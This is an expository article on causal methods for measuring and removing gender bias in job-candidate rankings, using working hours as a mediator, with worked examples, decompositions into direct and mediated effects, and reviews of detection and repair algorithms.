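# Counterfactual fairness in ranking job candidates, with working hours as a mediating variable

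## Candidate rankings, causal graphs and mediators

Candidate ranking software orders job applicants so that a recruiter can begin with those who seem to suit the job best. Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) note in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* that corporate openings often draw more than 200 applications each. Employers handle the volume with applicant tracking systems, which store, filter and rank applications. The resulting list can put a group of people at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it and the software holds no record of who belongs to the group. One branch of research on this problem uses causal diagrams to trace how a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender or race on which a ranking should not discriminate, affects a person's place in the list. Working hours are one possible route for this effect. Women look for part-time work more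 often than men do, so where most jobs are full-time, a program that rewards a match on hours will tend to place women lower.

### How software scores and sorts candidates

Most ranking programs give each candidate a single numerical score and sort by it. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe two generations of such a program at the job site Indeed in *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking*. The older one split a job description into required and preferred criteria, and a language model judged the candidate against each criterion separately, on a scale from explicitly satisfied to not met. The program converted each judgement to a fixed number, multiplied it by a weight and added up the results.

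A sum like this cannot represent interactions between criteria, such as a missing licence making every other strength irrelevant. The Indeed engineers therefore trained a smaller language model on 200,000 pairs of jobs and candidates. For each new pair, the model outputs a probability for every grade from 1 to 5, and the score is the average grade weighted by those probabilities. A candidate with a 50 per cent chance of grade 5, 30 per cent of grade 4 and 20 per cent of grade 3 scores 2.5 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 4.3. In a live trial, the share of suggested candidates whom employers kept was about 7 per cent higher with the new score than with the old one.

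*Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) divides the field into score-based ranking and learning to rank, and the two generations fall into these separate categories. In score-based ranking, a person supplies the score or a formula for it, and the software only calculates and sorts. In learning to rank, the software receives examples of candidates with preferences among them (grades, pairs with a winner, or whole ordered lists) and fits a model that ranks new candidates.

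Anyone with access to a formula can look up how much weight it gives to working hours. A learned ranker learns its weights from examples, which often come from past decisions. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment systems, point out that records of past behaviour mix up exposure, preference and qualification, so a candidate whom no recruiter clicked on may have been unsuitable or may have been listed too far down to be seen. Past decisions may also have been discriminatory. Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025), in *Study of the influence of a biased database on the prediction*, generated artificial hiring records that included discrimination and self-censorship by candidates, to test how well five standard algorithms trained on them could still find the best people. Indeed's ranker learned mostly from grades assigned by another language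 model, though recorded outcomes took precedence where they existed. It therefore depends less on past recruiters and more on the grading model.

### Why position matters

A score affects a candidate through their place in the ranking, and one person moves up only if another moves down. Recruiters rarely give every place the same attention. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) reports that human resources officers at a large European company aimed to spend one minute on each candidate, and some searched only part of the pool. A recruiter who stops after finding enough people who meet the basic requirements never reads the applications of equally good candidates further down.

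Fabris and colleagues measured the effect of list order with 142 online participants, who picked one or three people from lists of ten or twenty. If order had made no difference, half of the picks would have come from the bottom half of the list. The actual figure was 31 per cent for jobs with similar applicants and 18 per cent for jobs with widely varying applicants. Part of the shortfall reflects merit, since better candidates tended to be listed higher. Most professional recruiters also have more practice than these participants had. Still, small differences in score can produce large differences in attention. *Fair ranking* (2022) gives an example with four workers on a gig-economy platform, in which two groups differ only slightly in estimated relevance but receive 0.75 and 0.1875 of the expected attention. Those are the totals if the first place gets 0.5 and each later place gets half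 as much as the one above it.

### Demographic parity at top-k

Because the top of the ranking matters so much, a common fairness check covers only the first k places. A ranking satisfies demographic parity at top-k if each group's share of those places equals its share of all candidates. If half of the candidates are women and k is 4, two of the first four should be women.

The check is simple to run, but a failed check does not show what went wrong. Suppose four women and four men apply for a job, and the employer will interview the four who rank highest. The employer could use an "hours rule", which adds four points to the skill score of each candidate who is available full-time, or a "gender rule", which adds four points to the skill score of each man.

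| Candidate | Gender | Skill | Hours | Score, hours rule | Score, gender rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | woman | 9 | full-time | 13 | 9 |
| Ben | man | 8 | full-time | 12 | 12 |
| Clara | woman | 7 | part-time | 7 | 7 |
| David | man | 6 | full-time | 10 | 10 |
| Elin | woman | 5 | part-time | 5 | 5 |
| Felix | man | 4 | full-time | 8 | 8 |
| Greta | woman | 3 | part-time | 3 | 3 |
| Hugo | man | 2 | part-time | 2 | 6 |

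Ada, Ben, David and Felix get interviews under both rules. An auditor who counts one woman among the four sees the same gap under either rule. Sorting on skill alone could also produce that count in a different pool where the men happened to be more skilled.

A selector can equalize the numbers of women and men chosen without knowing why they were unequal. Zehlike and colleagues give a university admissions example with four women and four men, in which the top four by score include one woman. Swapping the fourth and fifth applicants restores parity and lowers the combined score of those admitted to interview by two points. The swap changes neither the scoring formula nor whatever produced the gap.

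### The causal graph

To tell the hours rule from the gender rule, one needs a description of what affects what. A causal graph provides it: a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. For the eight candidates it has four variables and these routes:

- gender → working hours → score
- gender → score
- skill → score

Working hours are a mediator here, a variable that the protected attribute affects and that affects the score. The mediated effect is the part of gender's effect that passes through hours, and the direct effect is the part that passes through no mediator in the graph. Gender's effect is entirely mediated under the hours rule and entirely direct under the gender rule.

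Missing arrows are also assumptions. The graph has no arrow from gender to skill, which rules out, for example, that employers have trained men more than women. If the graph included that arrow, skill would be a second mediator.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them vary together without either causing the other. For example, living far from the office might limit the hours a person can work and also lower their score in a program that rewards a short commute. Some of the association between hours and score would then come from distance. In *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022) give a hiring example in which wealth shapes both a candidate's politics and the quality of their schooling. Conservative candidates get selected more often, but their politics may not be the reason. A confounder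 can therefore produce a gap between groups even when the protected attribute has no effect.

Real applications contain far more than four variables, so researchers often group them. *PopResume* (2026), a study of AI résumé screeners, uses the standard fairness model, which divides variables into the protected attribute, confounders, mediators and the outcome. Analysts then don't need to know every causal arrow within a group.

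### Interventions and counterfactuals

A graph shows which variables affect which, but not by how much. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable and a term for its unobserved causes. Write G = 1 for a man and G = 0 for a woman, K for skill, H = 1 for full-time hours and H = 0 for part-time, and S for the score. One model that fits the table is:

- H = 1 if U > 0.75 − 0.5 × G, and otherwise H = 0
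- S = K + a × H + b × G

The unobserved term U represents everything apart from gender that determines a person's hours, such as their health. It is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A man works full-time if his U exceeds 0.25 and a woman if hers exceeds 0.75, so three in four men and one in four women work full-time, as in the table. Skill comes entirely from causes outside the model, and for simplicity the score has no unobserved term of its own. The hours rule sets a = 4 and b = 0, and the gender rule sets a = 0 and b = 4.

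An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, and the variables that depend on it change accordingly. Suppose the employer reorganises the job so that everybody can work full-time. In the model, this replaces the equation for H with H = 1, which removes the arrow from gender to hours. Under the hours rule, every candidate then gets the four points, so skill decides the order and Ada, Ben, Clara and David go to interview, two women and two men. Under the gender rule, the ranking stays the same. The intervention therefore distinguishes the two rules, which the number of women in the top four did not. Filtering the existing list for full-time candidates is a different operation, because it leaves everyone's hours unchanged and returns one woman and three men.

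A counterfactual starts from what is known about a particular person and asks, for example, what Clara's score would have been had she been a man. Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020), in *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, compute such values by changing the protected attribute, keeping the person's own unobserved terms, and recalculating every variable downstream. Clara works part-time, so her U is at most 0.75. As a man she would work full-time if her U exceeded 0.25, which is true of two thirds of the values still possible for her. Under the hours rule, her score would rise from 7 to 11, enough for third place, with a probability of two thirds, and otherwise stay at 7. Under the gender rule, it would certainly rise to 11. Counterfactual fairness requires, roughly, that Clara's result be the same whether she is a woman or a man.

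### Why deleting the gender column is not enough

Hiding gender from the software fixes only the gender rule. Without the four points for men, that rule ranks candidates by skill alone, and the top four again has two women and two men. The hours rule never used gender, so its ranking stays the same. Gender influences candidates' working hours in their lives outside the program, and it affects the ranking through those hours.

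Iommi, Mastropietro and colleagues simulated this on a larger scale in *Causal Synthetic Data Generation in Recruitment* (2025). Their score used education, experience, skills and how well the candidate's preferred hours matched the job's, but not gender. In the artificial data, 76 per cent of the men but only 41 per cent of the other candidates wanted full-time work, while nearly 87 per cent of the jobs were full-time. Men were over-represented at the top when the match on hours counted towards the score, and the disparity disappeared when that match had zero weight. The size of the effect depends on the simulation's settings, but the mechanism needs only the two arrows in gender → hours → score.

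Learning to rank can also turn a direct effect of gender in past decisions into a mediated effect in the new score. An employer that used the gender rule for years might train a ranker on its past choices, with the gender column removed. The four people it chose (Ada, Ben, David and Felix) all work full-time, and the four it passed over all work part-time. A model trained on skill and hours could therefore reproduce those choices perfectly from hours alone. It would then score people higher for full-time availability, which the employer had never rewarded.

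### Direct and indirect discrimination

European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, terms that resemble direct and mediated effects. *Directive 2006/54/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) covers equal treatment of men and women at work, including selection criteria in recruitment. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably on grounds of sex than someone else in a comparable situation, as the gender rule plainly does. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies the rule and the means are appropriate and necessary. The hours rule could fall under this second definition, and its lawfulness would then depend on the justification.

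The legal categories do not exactly match the paths in the graph. Maternity leave is a mediator when drawn between gender and score, yet the directive counts any less favourable treatment of a woman related to it as discrimination, with no test of justification. Conversely, member states may permit a difference of treatment based on a characteristic related to sex where the work genuinely requires that characteristic and the requirement is proportionate, so even a direct effect of gender on score is not always unlawful. The legal definitions also do not refer to a graph, whereas the size of the direct effect depends on which mediators the analyst includes in one.

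### The question a mediator leaves open

A gap that runs through a mediator can be fair or unfair. Binkyte and colleagues cite graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where 44 per cent of male applicants but little more than a third of female applicants got in. Rates within departments were roughly equal, and the overall gap arose because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Choice of department is the mediator here, and whether the gap is unfair depends on whether that choice is an acceptable reason for it.

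It is also hard to say whether a ranking is unfair when differences in working hours produce a gap between men and women. An employer may really need somebody at the desk five days a week. Clara may work part-time because the care of her children falls to her rather than their father, an arrangement that neither she nor the employer created.

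## Splitting a gap between groups into direct and mediated effects

If a ranking program rewards long hours and also marks women down for being women, the gap between women's and men's scores has two sources. An employer may be able to defend the part that comes from hours but will struggle to defend the rest, so the size of each part matters. Analysts can divide the gap using mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that researchers in medicine and the social sciences use to find out how a cause produces its effect.

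### A model of hours and scores

The example with eight candidates distinguished only full-time from part-time work. Let H now be the number of hours a week that a person can work, and let Q be a skill that gender does not affect. G is 1 for women and 0 for men. This reverses the earlier coding, so that negative numbers mean a disadvantage for women. Two equations describe the candidates' hours and the program's score:

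- H = 40 − 8 × G + U
- S = H + Q − 3 × G

U stands for everything apart from gender that affects a person's hours. It averages zero for both women and men, and the two groups are equally skilled on average. Men can therefore work 40 hours on average and women 32. The program awards one point per hour and deducts three points from every woman. Women score 11 points lower than men on average, 8 because of their hours and 3 because of the deduction.

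We can read the direct and mediated parts of this gap straight from the equations, without any theory. The formal definitions give the same answer here and also apply to equations of any other form.

### Total, direct and mediated effects

H(1) is the number of hours a person would work as a woman, and H(0) is the number the same person would work as a man. S(1, H(0)) is the score the program would give that person if it scored them as a woman but they worked the hours they would work as a man. E[…] is the average over all candidates.

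- Total effect = E[S(1, H(1))] − E[S(0, H(0))]. In words: the average score if everyone were a woman, minus the average score if everyone were a man. In the model this is −11.
- Natural direct effect = E[S(1, H(0))] − E[S(0, H(0))]. In words: the change in the average score if the program scored everyone as a woman, while they kept the hours they would work as men. This is −3.
- Natural indirect effect = E[S(0, H(1))] − E[S(0, H(0))]. In words: the change in the average score if everyone worked the hours they would work as a woman, while the program went on scoring them as men. This is −8, the mediated effect.

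The formulas come from Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland had already defined the direct effect in 1992, calling it "pure", and Pearl renamed it "natural". "Natural" refers to the hours, which stay at whatever each person would have worked as a man. To find what Pearl calls a controlled direct effect, an analyst instead sets everyone's hours to one chosen number, such as 40, and compares the scores of women and men. Mediated effects have no controlled version, because no choice of hours removes the direct effect of gender on the score.

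One of Pearl's examples is a dispute over sex discrimination in hiring. A US appeals court wrote in 1996 that the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". Pearl presents the natural direct effect as a literal translation of this test. With men as the starting point, it measures how men's hiring would change if employers treated their applications as though they came from women. The indirect effect measures how men's hiring would change if men had women's qualifications.

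Pearl also uses the indirect effect to predict the difference in hiring that would remain if a law forbade employers to ask about gender and nothing else revealed it. In the hours model, dropping the term −3 × G leaves a gap of eight points. This prediction assumes that the rest of the formula stays the same, but a ranker retrained on old decisions may put more weight on hours.

### Effects along chosen paths

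Hours can affect a score in more than one way. Suppose that people who work longer hours also gather more recent experience, R = 0.25 × H, and that the program adds R to the score. The total effect of gender is now −13. An employer might accept hours as a criterion but object to counting them a second time as experience, and would then want to know how much the following path contributes:

- gender → working hours → experience → score

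Holding hours constant would block this path along with the others. Pearl's solution is to let a variable take different values in different equations. The arrows on the chosen path carry the values that belong to a woman, and all other arrows carry the values that belong to a man:

- Path-specific effect = E[S with G = 1 along the chosen paths and G = 0 along all others] − E[S(0, H(0))]. In words: the change in the average score if gender changed from man to woman but only the chosen paths transmitted the change.

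The effect along the path through experience is the change in the average man's score when his experience is what 32 hours would have given him but his 40 hours still enter the score directly. His experience falls from 10 points to 8, so the effect is −2. The direct effect is the special case in which the chosen set of paths contains only the arrow from gender to score, and the mediated effect is the special case in which it contains every other path.

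Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, develop the idea by blocking arrows in a causal graph. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia and severe headaches, which patients treat with antibiotics and painkillers. A doctor who suspects that AZT and antibiotics interact badly might ask how AZT would affect survival if antibiotics acted on survival only as they would have without AZT. On the graph, this means blocking the arrow from antibiotics to survival and leaving the rest open. The resulting effect differs from both the direct effect of AZT and the effect of all of its side effects.

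The paper's main result is a graphical test for whether experiments can reveal such an effect, and the effect in the antibiotics example fails it. The path through experience has the same structural problem, because hours affect the score both along the chosen path and along a blocked arrow. The value of −2 can be computed only because the example supplies the equations.

### When the paths interact

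So far the parts have added up to the total. They need not do so if the program judges the same hours differently in women and in men. Return to the model without experience and add a penalty on women's short hours:

- S = H + Q − 3 × G − 0.5 × G × (40 − H)

The new term subtracts half a point from a woman's score for each hour she works below 40 and adds half a point for each hour above 40. Going from 40 hours to 32 therefore lowers a man's score by eight points and a woman's by twelve. The average scores, leaving out skill, are as follows.

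| | Hours as a man (40) | Hours as a woman (32) |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as a man | 40 | 32 |
| Scored as a woman | 37 | 25 |

The total effect is 25 − 40 = −15. The natural direct effect compares the two rows at men's hours and is still 37 − 40 = −3. The natural indirect effect compares the two columns at men's scoring and is still 32 − 40 = −8. The two effects add up to −11, which leaves −4. This remainder arises only when a candidate both works a woman's hours and is scored as a woman, so it can't be attributed to either path alone.

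The table gives two ways to get from 40 to 25. If the scoring changes first, the score falls by 3, then by another 12 when the hours change. If the hours change first, it falls by 8, then by another 7 when the scoring changes. Published definitions of the direct and mediated effects differ in which of these steps they use.

| Steps counted | Direct effect | Mediated effect | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
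| First step of each route | −3 | −8 | −4 |
| Scoring first, then hours | −3 | −12 | 0 |
| Hours first, then scoring | −7 | −8 | 0 |
| Last step of each route | −7 | −12 | +4 |

Pearl's natural direct and mediated effects both start from the same baseline group, as do those in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025). *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) measures the direct effect from the starting group and the mediated effect from the other group, with its sign reversed, so the two parts add up exactly to the gap. This method gives direct and mediated effects of −3 and −12 with men as the starting group, and −7 and −8 with women. The extra penalty moves from one part to the other when the analyst swaps the groups. In a linear model such as the original one, a change and its reverse have equal and opposite effects, so all four rows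 of the table would agree.

The choice of split can matter a great deal in a dispute. An employer who defends hours as a criterion would prefer a direct effect of −3 and a mediated effect of −12, which leaves only three points to explain. But the four disputed points exist because the formula deducts more for a woman's missing hours than for a man's. Removing gender from the formula would shrink the gap by seven points, from 15 to 8.

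A third option is to report the four points separately. Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, discusses a decomposition by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele with three terms: the direct effect, the mediated effect, and an interaction that measures how much the direct effect changes between men's hours and women's hours. In the model, the interaction is −7 − (−3) = −4. (The formula as printed subtracts in the opposite order, which flips the sign.) Plečko proposes testing whether the interaction differs significantly from zero and using a simpler decomposition if it does not. Reporting the interaction separately is still safer in a small applicant pool, where a test can easily miss an interaction of four points.

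### From a ranked list to a causal graph

Early causal methods for detecting discrimination dealt with yes-or-no decisions. *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2018) extended them to rankings. It begins with ten job applicants, five from a racial group that the recruiting system may favour and five from another group. Each applicant has an interview grade and an education grade. One ranker sorts the applicants by the average of the two grades, and another adds two points for everyone in the favoured group.

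| Applicant | Group | Interview | Education | Average | Average with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u6 | other | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| u8 | other | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| u7 | other | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| u10 | other | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| u4 | favoured | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| u5 | favoured | 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| u9 | other | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| u2 | favoured | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| u3 | favoured | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
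| u1 | favoured | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Without the bonus, the ranker uses only qualifications, and the top four all come from the other group. This ranking fails statistical parity, which requires demographic parity at top-k for every k. With the bonus, the ranker uses race. Each group then gets half of the first four places, half of the first six and half of the first eight, so the ranking passes.

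The favoured group's grades average 2.1 and the other group's average 4.0. If race affects grades in the causal graph, this difference is a mediated effect of −1.9 for the favoured group, and the bonus is a direct effect of +2. This explains the result, because the two effects almost cancel and a count of group members reflects only their sum.

To find such effects in a real list, Wu and colleagues first turn places into scores. One person's place depends on everyone else's, so places make poor variables for a causal graph. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for paired comparisons, assigns each person a score s such that the chance of person i ranking above person j is

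- p = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

A candidate has a 50 per cent chance of ranking above another with the same score, a 73 per cent chance with a one-point lead, and an 88 per cent chance with a two-point lead. The software searches for the scores that make the observed order most probable. A single complete list can't determine the scale of the scores, because widening all the gaps between them always makes the observed order more probable. The result therefore depends on where the search stops.

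The next step is to learn the graph from data with the PC algorithm, which starts with a connection between every pair of variables and deletes a connection when statistical tests find the two variables independent given some of the others. Wu and colleagues assume that nothing in the graph affects the protected attribute and that the score affects nothing else. They then fit a separate normal distribution to the scores for each combination of values of the protected attribute and the other variables that affect the score.

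One way to split the gap is to define direct discrimination as the effect along the arrow from the protected attribute to the score, and indirect discrimination as the effect along paths through "redlining attributes", a term that recalls the refusal of loans to residents of certain neighbourhoods. The analyst has to name these attributes in advance. Effects through any other mediator, such as education, count as explained, so in choosing the redlining attributes, the analyst judges which paths are acceptable.

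With + for the favoured group, − for the disfavoured group, q for a profile of the remaining variables and μ for an average score, the direct effect is

- Σ (μ(+, q) − μ(−, q)) × P(q | −)

In words: for each profile, take the difference in average score between the two groups, and average these differences over the profiles as they occur in the disfavoured group. If every mediator is a redlining attribute, the indirect effect is

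- Σ μ(−, q) × (P(q | +) − P(q | −))

The mediated effect is how much the disfavoured group's overall average score would change if the group had the favoured group's mix of profiles but kept its own average score for each profile. The formulas for the direct and mediated effects both start from the disfavoured group. For the hours model with the extra penalty, they give 7 and 12 points. These add up to 19, more than the total of 15, because both include the interaction.

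### Detecting and removing the effects

The detection algorithm, FDetect, divides each effect by the favoured group's average score and reports discrimination if the ratio exceeds a threshold. It also runs the comparison in the opposite direction to catch discrimination against the favoured group. Wu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05, which the UK's Equality and Human Rights Commission regards as significant for gender pay gaps. The analogy with pay is loose because pay has a true zero and Bradley-Terry scores do not. Adding ten points to everyone's score would lower the ratio without changing any of the probabilities.

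A second algorithm, FRank, repairs the ranking. It computes new average scores for each combination of group and profile that bring all the ratios down to the threshold while differing as little as possible from the old averages. It then shifts each person's score by the same amount as the average for their combination and sorts the list again. Two people with the same group and profile keep their relative order.

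The experiments use German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, with age as the protected attribute and housing as the redlining attribute. Wu and colleagues kept eight of the 20 attributes and built three rankings.

| Ranking by | Known discrimination | Direct ratio | Indirect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all eight attributes | direct and indirect | 0.231 | 0.055 |
| The same sum without age | indirect only | 0.026 | 0.061 |
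| Amount of credit | unknown | 0.005 | 0.013 |

FDetect correctly classified both rankings that had a known answer, though the indirect ratios passed the threshold only narrowly. It found no discrimination in the ranking by credit amount, but two of three older measures that compare group shares came out above 0.05. Those measures have no official threshold, and Wu and colleagues used 0.05 for lack of a better figure, so the disagreement is weak evidence of which method is right.

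FRank reduced both ratios for the first ranking to 0.050. FA\*IR, which guarantees a minimum number of protected candidates at every depth of the list, left them at 0.077 and 0.066. FairGen, which mixes the groups in chosen proportions, left them at 0.234 and 0.064. In the ranking by credit amount, where age had almost no direct effect, FairGen raised the direct ratio from 0.005 to 0.250 by mixing age groups evenly.

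FRank succeeded partly because the experiment measures the same ratios that FRank constrains. But it also rearranged the first ranking more than either competing method, by both of the paper's measures of distance between rankings. On these measures, it rearranged the ranking between 1.6 and 2.2 times as much as FairGen did. Loosening the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 reduced the rearrangement by about two fifths.

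Employers usually care about the top of the list, but an effect on average scores does not directly measure the effect on who gets an interview. Wu and colleagues prove that a small enough effect on scores keeps the effect on a shortlist below a chosen limit, for any cut-off above the average score for every profile, provided that both groups' scores vary equally around their averages.

### Gaps that are not effects

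Wu and colleagues assume that nothing in the graph affects the protected attribute, so the total effect in their method equals the observed gap. In real applicant pools, the two can differ. Suppose that the employer in the hours model has equal numbers of female and male applicants, that the women are 38 years old on average and the men 42, and that the program adds half a point per year of age. Women now score 17 points lower than men on average. Two of those points come from the age difference, which gender does not cause. Scoring a woman as a man and giving her a man's hours would not change her age, so those two points are not part of the total effect.

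The standard fairness model, which Plečko and Bareinboim introduced, allows for such gaps. Besides the protected attribute, the mediators and the outcome, it includes a group of confounders, which the attribute does not affect but which may share unobserved causes with it. Arrows run from the attribute and the confounders to the mediators, and from all three to the outcome. The model assumes that no two groups of variables share unobserved causes, except the attribute and the confounders.

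Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the model with COMPAS, software that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. The share of people it classified as high-risk was 9 percentage points higher among non-white people than among white people. Race is the protected attribute, age and gender are confounders, and the mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. Part of the 9 points could reflect differences in age between the racial groups, which would not be an effect of race.

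They call this part of a gap spurious. To measure it, they compare setting an attribute with observing it. If everyone in the applicant pool were a man, the average age would still be 40, whereas the actual men are 42 on average, so the average score would be one point below that of the actual men. If everyone were a woman, the average score would be one point above that of the actual women, who are 38. The difference between the two figures is the spurious part, −1 − 1 = −2. The whole gap then splits as follows:

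- observed gap = direct effect + mediated effect + spurious part
- −17 = −3 − 12 − 2

The mediated effect here is the version that includes the interaction. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) credits a similar three-way split to earlier work by Zhang and Bareinboim and turns it into a fairness requirement. Someone lists the paths that business necessity justifies, and the part of the gap along every other path must be zero. Plečko points out that causal and spurious parts can also interact. For example, if the program gave points for age only to men, the two points would depend on gender and age together.

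*Fair Enough?* (2023) describes spurious effects as lying causally before the protected attribute. They can still matter legally. Plečko and Bareinboim associate direct effects with disparate treatment, the US doctrine against using race or sex in a decision. They associate both mediated and spurious effects with disparate impact, which concerns neutral practices that harm one group more than another. A bonus for age could therefore raise a legal question about women even though gender has no effect on age.

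Averages can also hide a direct effect. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up where young women are 20 percentage points less likely to be hired than young men, and older men are 20 points less likely to be hired than older women. Half of the applicants are young, so the natural direct effect over the whole pool is zero, although gender influences every decision. In this example, a larger share of the women than of the men are young, so averaging over the women alone gives a nonzero direct effect. Estimating effects within narrower groups reveals more but requires stronger assumptions.

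The split also depends on how the analyst classifies the variables. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder. An analyst looking for redlining would call it a mediator, since race can affect where people are able to live, and the part of the gap linked to zip code would then count as mediated instead of spurious. If the analyst groups all mediators together, and working hours, career breaks and years of experience all differ between women and men, the analysis gives a single mediated effect for the three. An employer who wants to defend only the effect of working hours then needs path-specific effects to separate it from the others.

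## How working hours carry gender into a ranking

An employer who wants to defend working hours as a criterion first has to say which hours they mean. A candidate's data might include the contract they want, the hours they worked in earlier jobs, their overtime, when they can work, or their accumulated experience. A program could score any of these as "working hours", and an employer would learn something different from each.

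| Data | What an employer can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Contract sought | Whether the person wants the hours on offer | Whether they would accept other hours |
| Hours in past jobs | How much they worked on an earlier employer's terms | How much they want to work now |
| Overtime | Whether they took extra work when it came up | Why they took it and how much notice they had |
| Available times | Whether they can cover a particular shift | How many hours they want in total |
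| Experience | How much practice they have had | How much they learned from it |

The hours people work often differ from the hours they want. *Similar, but Different* (Mazei, Backhaus and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a 2019 telephone survey of German employees, 58 per cent wanted to work fewer hours than they did and 8 per cent wanted to work more. Past hours are therefore a poor guide to the contract someone would choose.

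A candidate's years of experience depend on how the program counts them. Somebody who has worked half-time for ten years has ten years of experience by the calendar and five in full-time equivalents. If the program uses full-time equivalents, working hours affect the score through experience, even if the program gives no weight to hours themselves.

### A simulation with an adjustable arrow

Iommi and colleagues simulated a ranking that favoured men without using gender. They used "working hours" to mean whether a candidate wants a full-time or a part-time contract, and they drew one causal graph for job offers and another for CVs.

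The graph for job offers came from four interviews with human resources staff at three Italian companies, with more than 50, 200 and 5,000 employees. Hiring there usually starts with the annual budget, which affects the seniority the company looks for and the type of contract and hours it offers. The staff then work out which skills the job needs and ask for the degree and years of experience that normally go with them. Sometimes they begin with an ideal candidate and trim the profile to fit the budget. Whether a job is advertised as full-time may therefore depend as much on what the department could get approved as on how long the work takes.

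The interviews dealt with job offers, so they are not evidence for the arrow from gender to working hours in the CV graph. Iommi and colleagues based that arrow on research by Mazei and colleagues and made its strength adjustable.

Each run generated 300 job offers and 1,000 CVs, half of them for men and half for women and non-binary people. The program ranked all 1,000 candidates for every offer, and the researchers repeated this ten times for each setting. The score was a weighted sum of four matches plus a very small random term:

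- score = 0.8 × education + 0.5 × experience + 1.0 × skills + w × hours + noise

Education counts as 1 if the candidate has at least the required level, and experience counts as 1 if their years fall within the range in the offer. Skills is the share of required skills the candidate has. Hours counts as 1 if the candidate wants the type of contract on offer and 0 otherwise. Iommi and colleagues tried four values for the weight w: 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. At the highest weight, wanting the wrong contract lowers a candidate's score as much as having none of the required skills.

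With the arrow at its original strength, 76 per cent of the men and 41 per cent of the others want full-time work. On a full-time offer, men therefore get 0.76w points for hours on average and the others get 0.41w, a gap of 0.35w. On a part-time offer the gap reverses, because only 24 per cent of the men match it, compared with 59 per cent of the others. Since 86.6 per cent of the offers are full-time and 13.3 per cent are part-time, the average gap in men's favour is:

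- 0.866 × 0.35w − 0.133 × 0.35w ≈ 0.26w

This result depends partly on how many full-time and part-time jobs employers offer. If there were as many part-time offers as full-time ones, the average gap would be zero, although men would still have the advantage on full-time offers and other candidates on part-time ones.

Iommi and colleagues then changed the hours that one group wanted and left the other group's hours unchanged. The table lists some of their settings, with the gaps calculated as before. A negative gap favours women and non-binary candidates.

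| Men wanting full-time | Others wanting full-time | Gap on a full-time offer | Average gap over all offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 98% | −0.22w | −0.16w |
| 76% | 74% | 0.02w | 0.01w |
| 76% | 41% | 0.35w | 0.26w |
| 76% | 13% | 0.63w | 0.46w |
| 42% | 40% | 0.02w | 0.01w |
| 5% | 39% | −0.34w | −0.25w |

Men took more of the top places in the rankings as the other group moved towards part-time work, and fewer as men did. When both groups wanted full-time work about equally often, they had nearly equal chances of reaching the top at every weight. This happened both when three quarters of all candidates wanted full-time work and when only two fifths did, so an even ranking does not show which of these labour markets produced it.

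In this simulation, gender affects the ranking only through working hours. Any disagreement about whether the ranking is fair is therefore a disagreement about how much weight hours should get.

The simulation simplifies hiring by having all candidates compete for all offers, whereas many people who want part-time work would never apply for a full-time job. A real applicant pool might therefore show a smaller gap in scores but contain fewer women. Experience in the CV graph also depends on age and not on past hours, so the simulation omits a second way that working hours carry gender into a ranking in real careers.

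The figures of 76 and 41 per cent are also best treated as assumptions. Iommi and colleagues explain how a language model extracted the hours from 10,000 Spanish job offers, inferring them from context where the text did not mention them. They do not explain where they got the hours that candidates wanted. Their CVs came from FINDHR, a European project to which people donated CVs for research. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo, 2025) describes a set of 1,730 artificial CVs from the same project, with sections for education, experience and skills but none for the contract sought.

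### The size of the arrow in real labour markets

Kopp (2024), in *Do Recruiters Penalize Men Who Prefer Low Hours?*, studied Job-Room, the recruitment site of the Swiss public employment service, where jobseekers state the hours they want as a percentage of a full-time job. Between June 2020 and May 2021, 92 per cent of the men and 65 per cent of the women asked for full-time work.

Most other statistics cover the hours people already work. Kopp cites the Swiss Labour Force Survey of 2019, in which 60 per cent of employed women and 18 per cent of employed men worked part-time. In the 2019 survey that Mazei and colleagues used, 51 per cent of the women and 94 per cent of the men worked at least 35 hours a week. They also cite the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which put part-time work in 2021 at 28 per cent for women and 17 per cent for men. The last column of the table shows the average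 gap that each difference would produce in the simulation if 86.6 per cent of offers were full-time everywhere.

| Group | Men full-time | Women full-time | Difference in points | Average gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
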